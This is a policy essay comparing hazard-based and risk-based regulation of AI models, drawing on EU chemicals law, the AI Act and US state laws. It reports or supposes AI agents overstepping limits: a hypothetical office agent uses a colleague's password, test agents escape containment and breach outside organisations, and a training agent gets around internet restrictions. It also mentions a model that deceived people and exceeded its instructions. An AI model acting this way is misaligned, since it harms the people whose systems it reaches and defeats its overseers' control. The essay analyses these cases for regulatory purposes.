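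The model's developer might notice in its own tests that the model generally tends to break instructions, but it wouldn't know how the tool treats older applicants at a particular company. Twenty badly handled applications are also too few to count as a systemic risk. The software company knows much more about the applicants but probably can't retrain the model, so it needs the developer to fix the problem permanently. In the UK, an applicant could bring a discrimination claim, but would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

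The purpose test can also shift a provider's duties onto a user. Under Article 25, someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on those duties. If a manager pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, a use the software's maker may never have intended, the employer could acquire many technical duties that it has no practical means of carrying out.

A small firm uses the model as an office agent to update its website, order supplies and answer email. At 50 runs a day, the agent breaks an instruction about once every 20 days. One day a login has expired, so it finds and uses a colleague's password. None of this work is on the Annex III list. The high-risk rules would apply if the firm ran an electricity grid and the agent was a safety component, even though the agent might have fewer permissions there than in the office.

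Data-protection law requires the firm to secure the personal records it holds, and someone whose computers the agent damages may be able to sue the firm. Criminal laws on hacking usually require intent, which the firm didn't have. Apart from data protection, these laws mostly take effect once there is damage.

Here the model-level rules do more, because under the EU's Code the developer should consider both tools and loss of control. But the developer can't know which passwords the agent could find on a customer's network. Restricting the agent to the files it needs would be the easiest protection, but neither the rules for systemic-risk models nor the Annex III duties require this customer to do it.

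**Published weights.** The developer now puts the weights online for anyone to download. Some general-purpose models with published weights are exempt from part of the Act's paperwork, but systemic-risk models aren't. The developer has to assess the model before release and can't recall the copies afterwards.

Somebody who fine-tunes a copy may make it worse without becoming responsible for it as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual threshold for becoming a new provider is a third of the computation used to train the original, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations here. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short examples would take less than a millionth of that.

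A use-based rule applies regardless of where a model came from. A company in the EU that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded copy of a model has the same duties as one that pays for access. The rule does little about a fraudster who runs a copy at home, or a user in a country with no such rule. For these cases, Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the whole *risk chain*, the sequence of steps from a harmful intention to the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers, whichever model the person consulted. These controls work only where the harm depends on something scarce, so they don't help when an agent misuses a password.

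The results also depend on the model's size. A 70-billion-parameter model falls below the EU's threshold. All the duties for the recruitment tool would still apply, but the rules for systemic-risk models would not require anyone to look for the propensity before the office agent used the model, unless the Commission classified the model as systemic-risk on other evidence.

### US state laws for large developers

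Several US states place duties on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the AI Act does. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That comes close to a rule about propensities, but only for extreme harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion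 in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 wouldn't cover the model in the four situations, because 3.6 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Wang and colleagues criticise a version of the New York bill for defining AI broadly enough to include simple prediction software, although its provisions on stolen weights were clearly meant for generative models. An Illinois law, SB 315, also targets large developers.

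A revenue threshold is loosely related to exposure, because companies with more customers usually earn more, and it spares small companies the cost of compliance. But it does not measure exposure or hazard. A start-up with little revenue could train a model as hazardous as a large company's, and California would not require it to publish a safety framework.

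## Choosing between hazard-based and risk-based rules for AI models

A legislator who chooses to regulate models, and not just their uses, still has to decide whether the rules should depend on exposure. Campaigners, toxicologists and officials have argued for decades over the same choice in European chemical policy. Most of their arguments apply to AI in some form, but a few rely on facts about chemicals that aren't true of models.

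### The case for putting hazard first

ChemSec, which campaigns for stricter chemical law, argues for hazard-based rules mainly by criticizing risk assessment. Assessing the risk of a particular use requires an estimate of exposure, and ChemSec doubts that anyone can estimate this well for a widely used substance. The assessor would have to follow the substance from factory workers, through years in people's homes, to waste and recycling. Authorities don't know all the places where companies use hazardous chemicals. Persistent chemicals such as PFAS spread through water and build up in the food chain, and people are exposed to many substances at once, which makes the combined effect hard to predict.

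ChemSec also argues that no safe level exists for many of the worst substances, so even a perfect estimate of exposure wouldn't show that the exposure was harmless. It thinks waiting for good estimates does irreversible damage. Its examples include leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and bisphenol A, which stayed on sale while EFSA cut the tolerable intake about 200,000-fold. ChemSec thinks bisphenol A's early signs of toxicity and wide use should have led to a ban decades ago.

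ChemSec's weakest claim is that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. EU courts annulled the classification of titanium dioxide because the authorities couldn't show that they had considered all the relevant factors. A list of past disasters is also a biased sample, because there is no matching list of useful products that precautionary rules kept companies from making. But ChemSec accepts that a specific risk assessment might work in a sealed-off environment where the assessors know every route of exposure, and this concession matters a lot for AI.

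### The case for assessing risk

Ragnar Löfstedt, who directed a centre for risk management at King's College London, set out much of the opposing case. His article *Risk versus Hazard* (2011) draws on 45 interviews with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives about bisphenol A and the flame retardant decaBDE. He found no consensus about when regulation should be based on hazard and when on risk. The UK relied on risk more than Sweden did, and agencies within one country disagreed with each other.

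Chakraborty (2012), in *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate*, reports Löfstedt's explanation that governments are inconsistent because they choose whichever basis suits them politically. Löfstedt also warned that hazard-based rules ignore how likely harm is and could lead to bans on petrol, cars and computers. That warning seems exaggerated, because actual hazard-based rules single out a few grave harms. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't favour risk-based rules, since governments could also become consistent by all adopting hazard-based ones.

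Dave Bench, then chief scientist at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, made a better argument on the same panel. He argued that regulators can reduce a risk by limiting exposure, without changing the hazard or fully understanding it.

In 2020 the European Commission proposed much wider use of the generic risk approach, which assumes harmful exposure for whole types of product. Scientists at BfR, Germany's risk-assessment institute, objected in *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology as we know* (Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues, 2021). They argued that a purely hazard-based rule gives officials no way to judge whether a measure is proportionate. Knowing that fine titanium dioxide dust is dangerous to inhale doesn't show whether the substance is safe in toothpaste or wall paint. They also predicted that if a classification automatically leads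 to bans, companies will fight the classification. The titanium dioxide case ended roughly that way four years later. Another worry is that manufacturers will replace a well-studied substance with a less studied one that may be worse.

Herzler and colleagues accept some hazard-based rules. They think it proportionate that REACH bans the sale of category 1A and 1B carcinogens to the public, because people would otherwise very likely come into direct contact with them. They also have a good answer to the complaint that risk assessment delays regulation. They say the scientific assessment usually takes only a small part of the time needed to regulate a chemical, and most of the rest goes on procedure and on chasing data that companies should already have supplied. If they are right, skipping the exposure assessment would save less time than campaigners hope.

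The newest statement of this view is *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards* (Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a symposium that BfR organised in Berlin. It gives the example of ethanol and iodine, which hospitals use as disinfectants. If the EU classified either as a carcinogen or a hormone disruptor, the law on biocides would ban it as a disinfectant, while ethanol would stay legal in drinks. The example slightly overstates the problem, because the law allows exceptions where a ban would do disproportionate harm to society, though somebody would have to apply for the exception and defend it.

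All these groups have interests. ChemSec exists to campaign. BfR is a public body, but its job is risk assessment, and it would have less to do under purely hazard-based rules. The papers criticising hazard-based rules also share some authors. The toxicologist Alan Boobis signed a letter by Barile, Berry and colleagues (2021), *The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability*, in support of BfR, and helped to write another of the main papers on that side. Emanuela Testai signed the same letter and the 2026 position paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each paper had different authors. Other scientists disagreed with BfR. One group, most of whom worked at a German centre for environmental research, did so in Scholz, Brack and colleagues (2022), *The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability*. BfR replied in Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues (2022), *Reply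 to the opinion paper "The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability"*, that the group had not properly explained why it would be better to focus on hazard.

### Yes or no, bands, or a continuous scale

Boobis's other paper is *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021). One of its ten authors worked for Syngenta, which makes pesticides, and several others were independent consultants. Doe and colleagues think the two sides are arguing about the wrong thing. They attribute the trouble to how regulators record a hazard, and they distinguish three ways of recording it.

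| Way of recording a hazard | Chemical example | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The EU's carcinogen classification | The AI Act's presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Bands | Skin irritation, from corrosive to non-irritant | OpenAI's High and Critical levels |
| Continuous scale | An acceptable daily intake | A measured rate of harm per run |

Doe and colleagues classify the EU's carcinogen scheme as yes-or-no rather than banded, because its categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not potency.

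A yes-or-no class treats weak and potent carcinogens alike. According to guidance on EU classification, which Doe and colleagues quote, the dose that causes tumours in animals can vary by a factor of up to 10^9, the difference between a billionth of a gram and a gram.

Carcinogens already have potency bands, which an EU working group set in 1999 using T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the test animals. Potency is high below 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, medium from 1 to 100 mg, and low above that. Assessors then adjust the result, for example by moving a substance up a band if it damages DNA. The EU uses these bands only to set how much of a carcinogen a mixture may contain before the mixture also counts as carcinogenic. Doe and colleagues want to use them to classify the carcinogens themselves. Potency would still vary widely within bands. The medium band covers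 a hundredfold range, so if potency varies a billionfold overall, the remaining ten-millionfold falls in the high and low bands, which are open-ended. However, most known carcinogens are in the medium band.

Doe and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no class makes scientific sense only if its members don't differ in potency or severity, or if no exposure to them is safe. The second condition is probably not enough. Suppose two carcinogens have no safe dose, but one is a million times as potent. At the same low dose, the stronger one still causes about a million times as many cancers, which a regulator would want to know.

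Doe and colleagues' list of conditions also leaves out time and cost. A yes-or-no test can be the best available when nobody can measure potency yet and someone has to decide which substances to examine first. They partly accept this, since they find it understandable that regulators used yes-or-no classes before anyone had explored the dose-response curves. The assessment of AI models is arguably at that stage now.

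Bands also don't settle the dispute between hazard-based and risk-based rules. A rule that bans high-potency carcinogens and permits weak ones is still hazard-based, because regulators can apply it without estimating exposure. The European dispute is about whether officials can control exposure, whether a safe level exists, whether harm can be undone, and what anyone can know in advance. For AI models, the answers differ from one question to the next.

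### Can exposure be limited reliably?

Bench's argument fits AI testing well. A developer that doesn't know what a new model can do can run it on isolated computers, the sealed-off environment ChemSec had in mind. If the isolation holds, outsiders are safe no matter how hazardous the model is.

Containment of AI models failed several times in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR, reports that about 700 of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude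 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The causes differed. People had misconfigured Anthropic's tests and left a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents got around barriers that were supposed to hold. Better checklists might prevent the first kind of failure, but the second probably gets worse as models improve, because an agent's exposure depends partly on what it can do.

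These cases aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which would also require a count of the tests that stayed contained. Even a low rate might not be reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that containment fails in 1 out of 1,000 test campaigns and the leading developers together run 200 campaigns a year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent.

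A regulator shouldn't assume that exposure to an agent with strong hacking skills is zero because the developer tests it in an isolated environment. Ordinary security is probably enough for a model that reads scans on one hospital's computers. After release, a developer can limit exposure only if it hasn't published the model's weights.

### Is there a safe level of exposure?

Toxicologists disagree about how many substances have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues say evidence is accumulating that even hormone disruptors and chemicals that cause mutations have thresholds, but ChemSec says there is no safe level for many of these chemicals.

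An AI model usually has no threshold of use below which it poses no risk. If a model has some fixed chance of causing harm in each run, every run adds a little risk, just as regulators have traditionally assumed every small dose of radiation does. Some harms may have a threshold. A thousand agents that share information might manage an attack that ten could not, and a few misleading answers won't sway an election.

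A risk-based rule is possible even when there is no safe level. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues point out that REACH already regulates DNA-damaging carcinogens according to the likelihood of harm. A regulator can do the same for AI by deciding what chance of harm is acceptable. Courts also consider how likely harm is. In *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 British case that Chakraborty describes, a cricket ball flew out of a club's ground and hit someone in the road. The House of Lords held that a mere possibility of injury was not enough to make the club liable.

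For catastrophic harms, though, an exposure limit becomes impractical. Suppose a regulator accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model helps to cause a catastrophe, and the model's chance of doing so is 1 in a billion per run. The limit is then 100,000 runs a year, which a model with ten million runs a day would reach in less than 15 minutes. To sell such a model within the limit, its developer would have to make it less hazardous. The developer could not easily prove by testing that it had succeeded, because it would need about three billion runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in a billion.

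One reason to prefer hazard-based rules for the gravest harms from popular models is that exposure may be far above any acceptable level in every case. If so, the regulator learns very little from estimating it, and the hazard distinguishes one model from another.

### Is the harm reversible?

A regulator can start with a mild rule and tighten it after the first bad results, provided people can undo the harm. Otherwise, the first bad result may already do too much damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Herzler and colleagues quote, calls for precaution where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". When EFSA cut the limit for bisphenol A, it reduced people's future exposure but could not undo their past exposure.

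AI models cause both reversible and irreversible harms. A firm with backups can restore deleted records within hours. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a ranking tool treated unfairly, if someone notices. Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, or bring back people killed in an attack that a model helped to carry out.

Reversibility therefore depends on the harm and on how the developer releases the model, and only slightly on the amount of computation used in training. A law could account for this by requiring stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a service it can switch off.

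Restrictions can also do harm that is hard to reverse, as in the BfR scientists' example of replacing a well-studied chemical with a less studied one. If a rule makes a thoroughly tested model expensive, some customers will move to a cheaper, less tested one. A threshold based on training computation encourages this, because a developer can avoid the rule's duties by staying just below it.

### Can anyone know the exposure before release?

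The developer of a general-purpose model mostly doesn't know who will use it, for what, or with which tools. Chemical regulators have the same difficulty, even though chemical products change far more slowly than AI models. REACH has for years required companies to register their substances, yet Herzler and colleagues call missing data from companies one of the biggest obstacles to finding the dangerous ones.

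Even a rough answer about exposure can be useful. Herzler and colleagues examined the 23,001 substances that were on the REACH register in October 2020 to see how many could plausibly harm consumers in combination. They found that 2,969 had a relevant hazard, such as causing cancer or damaging organs after repeated exposure, but only 924 of those also had an expected consumer use. Checking for consumer use, without measuring doses, therefore ruled out about two thirds of the hazardous substances.

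Developers can answer equally crude questions before release, such as whether they will publish the weights, whether the model will be able to run code or reach the internet, and whether they will sell it to the public or only to vetted customers. They can answer these without forecasting the number of runs. A developer that runs the model itself can also control the exposure, for example by admitting 1,000 users first and raising the cap if nothing goes wrong.

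The four questions give different results for different models.

| Model | Can exposure be limited? | Is there a safe level? | Is harm reversible? | Is exposure known before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that reads scans on one hospital's computers | Yes | No, but the hospital can count errors and decide how many to accept | Sometimes, if a doctor rechecks the scan in time | Roughly, from the number of patients |
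| A popular chatbot on its developer's computers | Yes, once someone notices a problem | Not for grave misuse | Often | Only if the developer caps it |
| An agent with strong hacking skills, under test | Not reliably | No | It depends on what the agent reaches | No, because the test can itself expose outsiders |
| A very capable model with published weights | No | Not for grave misuse | No | No |

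A risk-based rule suits the hospital's model because the hospital can estimate and control the exposure. A hazard-based trigger is a better fit for the hacking agent and the published weights. For the chatbot, the law could use a hazard-based trigger for the gravest harms and let exposure determine how strict the remaining duties are. The AI Act does something similar for its systemic-risk models.

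### The laboratories' thresholds as hazard bands

A hazard-based trigger can have more than one level, and AI companies already sort their models this way. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of severe harm it tracks, such as cyberattacks. A model at the *High* level could make existing ways of causing the harm easier, and one at the *Critical* level could open up ways that didn't exist before. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

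These are hazard bands as Doe and colleagues use the term, since a model's band depends on what it can do, not on how many people use it. They have the advantage Doe and colleagues claim for bands, which is that precautions increase with the hazard. As with other bands, cases near a boundary are hard to classify. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Reasonable people could disagree about that judgement, and the company that made it also sells the model.

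OpenAI's levels sometimes mix the degree of hazard with the strength of the evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Someone who sees "High" can't tell whether a model has shown the ability or whether tests failed to rule it out. Toxicologists rate the two separately, using IARC's groups for the strength of the evidence and T25 for potency. AI companies could likewise report a hazard level and how sure they are of it.

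A more serious gap is that none of these four thresholds measures propensity. Two models could be equally good at hacking and both belong in the Critical band, even if one attempts an unauthorised attack in 1 run out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 10,000. The first would be a thousand times as hazardous for attacks that nobody requested. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and neither High nor Critical describes those faults.

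There are reasons to leave propensity out. A malicious user supplies the goal, so capability matters most for misuse. Capability also sets an upper limit on what a model can do, whereas propensities change with the conditions, as the conflicting results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. Both companies also test for deception and similar tendencies, though outside these bands.

Still, a regulator could add a second set of bands for how often a model exceeds explicit limits in a standard set of tasks, with illustrative boundaries at 1 run in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The 1999 working group also had to choose its boundaries, which it based on where most carcinogens fell. The group allowed adjustments, and an assessor might similarly move a model up a band if it often recognises that it is being tested, because its measured rate is then probably too low.

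### When a crude trigger pays for itself

A hazard-based trigger will cover some models that would never have caused harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the duties are and what harm they prevent.

Suppose the trigger covers 20 models and the duties cost €5 million for each, or €100 million in total. The duties are meant to prevent a single disaster that would cost €10 billion. They pay off on average if the probability that they avert the disaster is above

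$$\text{break-even probability} = \frac{\text{number of models} \times \text{cost per model}}{\text{loss}} = \frac{20 \times 5\ \text{million}}{10\ \text{billion}} = 1\%$$

This is the probability that the duties *avert* the disaster, which is lower than the probability that it would otherwise happen. If the disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening without the duties, and they would prevent it in one case out of five, the chance that they avert it is 1 per cent and the rule just breaks even.

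The result changes a great deal with the guesses.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The duties cost €20 million per model | 4% |
| The trigger covers 200 models | 10% |
| The loss is €1 billion | 10% |
| The loss is €100 billion | 0.1% |
| The rule bans the models, at a cost of €1 billion each | 200% |

The ban in the last row is never worthwhile, even if the disaster would be certain without it, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. This is a numerical example of the BfR scientists' point about proportionality. A trigger good enough to require testing may be far too crude to justify a ban.

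Errors in the guesses also multiply. If the true cost per model is three times the guess and the true loss is a third of the guess, the break-even probability rises from 1 to 9 per cent. If both errors go the other way, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody has data on how often such duties avert disasters, so one expert could defend a probability of 0.3 per cent and another 3 per cent, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the original example. The calculation mainly helps them find out which guess they disagree about.

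The calculation also leaves out some benefits and costs of the duties. They may prevent many smaller accidents, and a society might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure their homes. But the €5 million doesn't include the lost value of products that are delayed or never released.

The same method can compare a hazard-based rule with a risk-based one. Suppose a regulator first assesses the exposure of all 20 models, at €1 million each, and exempts the 10 with the least exposure. The assessments cost €20 million and the duties on the other 10 models cost €50 million, which is €30 million less in total than imposing the duties on all 20. But the assessors might exempt a model that later causes the disaster. If imposing the duties on all 20 models has a 1 per cent chance of averting the disaster, the duties are worth €100 million on average,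 and the risk-based rule is better as long as the exemptions lose less than 30 per cent of that protection. If the chance is 5 per cent, the duties are worth €500 million, and the risk-based rule is better only if the exemptions lose less than 6 per cent of the protection.

The case for skipping the exposure assessment gets stronger as the stakes rise and exposure estimates become less reliable, and weaker as the duties become more expensive.

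### Kaminski on what a risk calculation leaves out

Some objections apply to the whole method. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that treating the harms of AI as risks is itself a policy choice that brings "policy baggage" from other fields. She uses *risk regulation* broadly, for laws that rely on tools such as impact assessments and risk mitigation. Her criticism therefore also covers the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, although their trigger is mostly hazard-based.

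Her first complaint is that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt the technology, and tries to fix the technology until they can. It gives little attention to the possibility that nobody should use the technology for some purpose. OpenAI's plan to correct the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra with further training is a mild example, though the plan may well have been sensible.

She also argues that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and tends to overlook other harms and the marginalised people who often suffer them. The break-even example, for instance, includes a €10 billion disaster because someone could put a price on it, but leaves out the humiliation of an applicant whom a program rejects for no good reason. Risk regulation also doesn't usually compensate the injured. A rule's benefits can exceed its costs on average while the people it fails to protect receive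 nothing, so they would still need a right to sue.

Her complaint that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones is harder for a legislator to answer. Someone has to decide what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable and how much a life is worth in euros, and an assessor's spreadsheet can hide these decisions. A hazard-based rule doesn't remove the need for policy decisions, because someone still has to choose which hazards to list and where to set the threshold. In the titanium dioxide case, a dispute with large commercial consequences turned into an argument about the density of dust.

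Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, which differ in who has to answer to whom. The first is the heavily quantitative assessment that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The second uses assessments for democratic oversight, as American environmental law does. The third, from Britain, directs inspectors to where the risks are greatest. In the fourth, companies manage their own risks, using standards such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The EU's Code of Practice resembles this fourth model in its daily work, although the AI Office can demand the results. A legislator who prefers one of the others could keep the same trigger but change who does the assessment, who can read it and who can challenge it.
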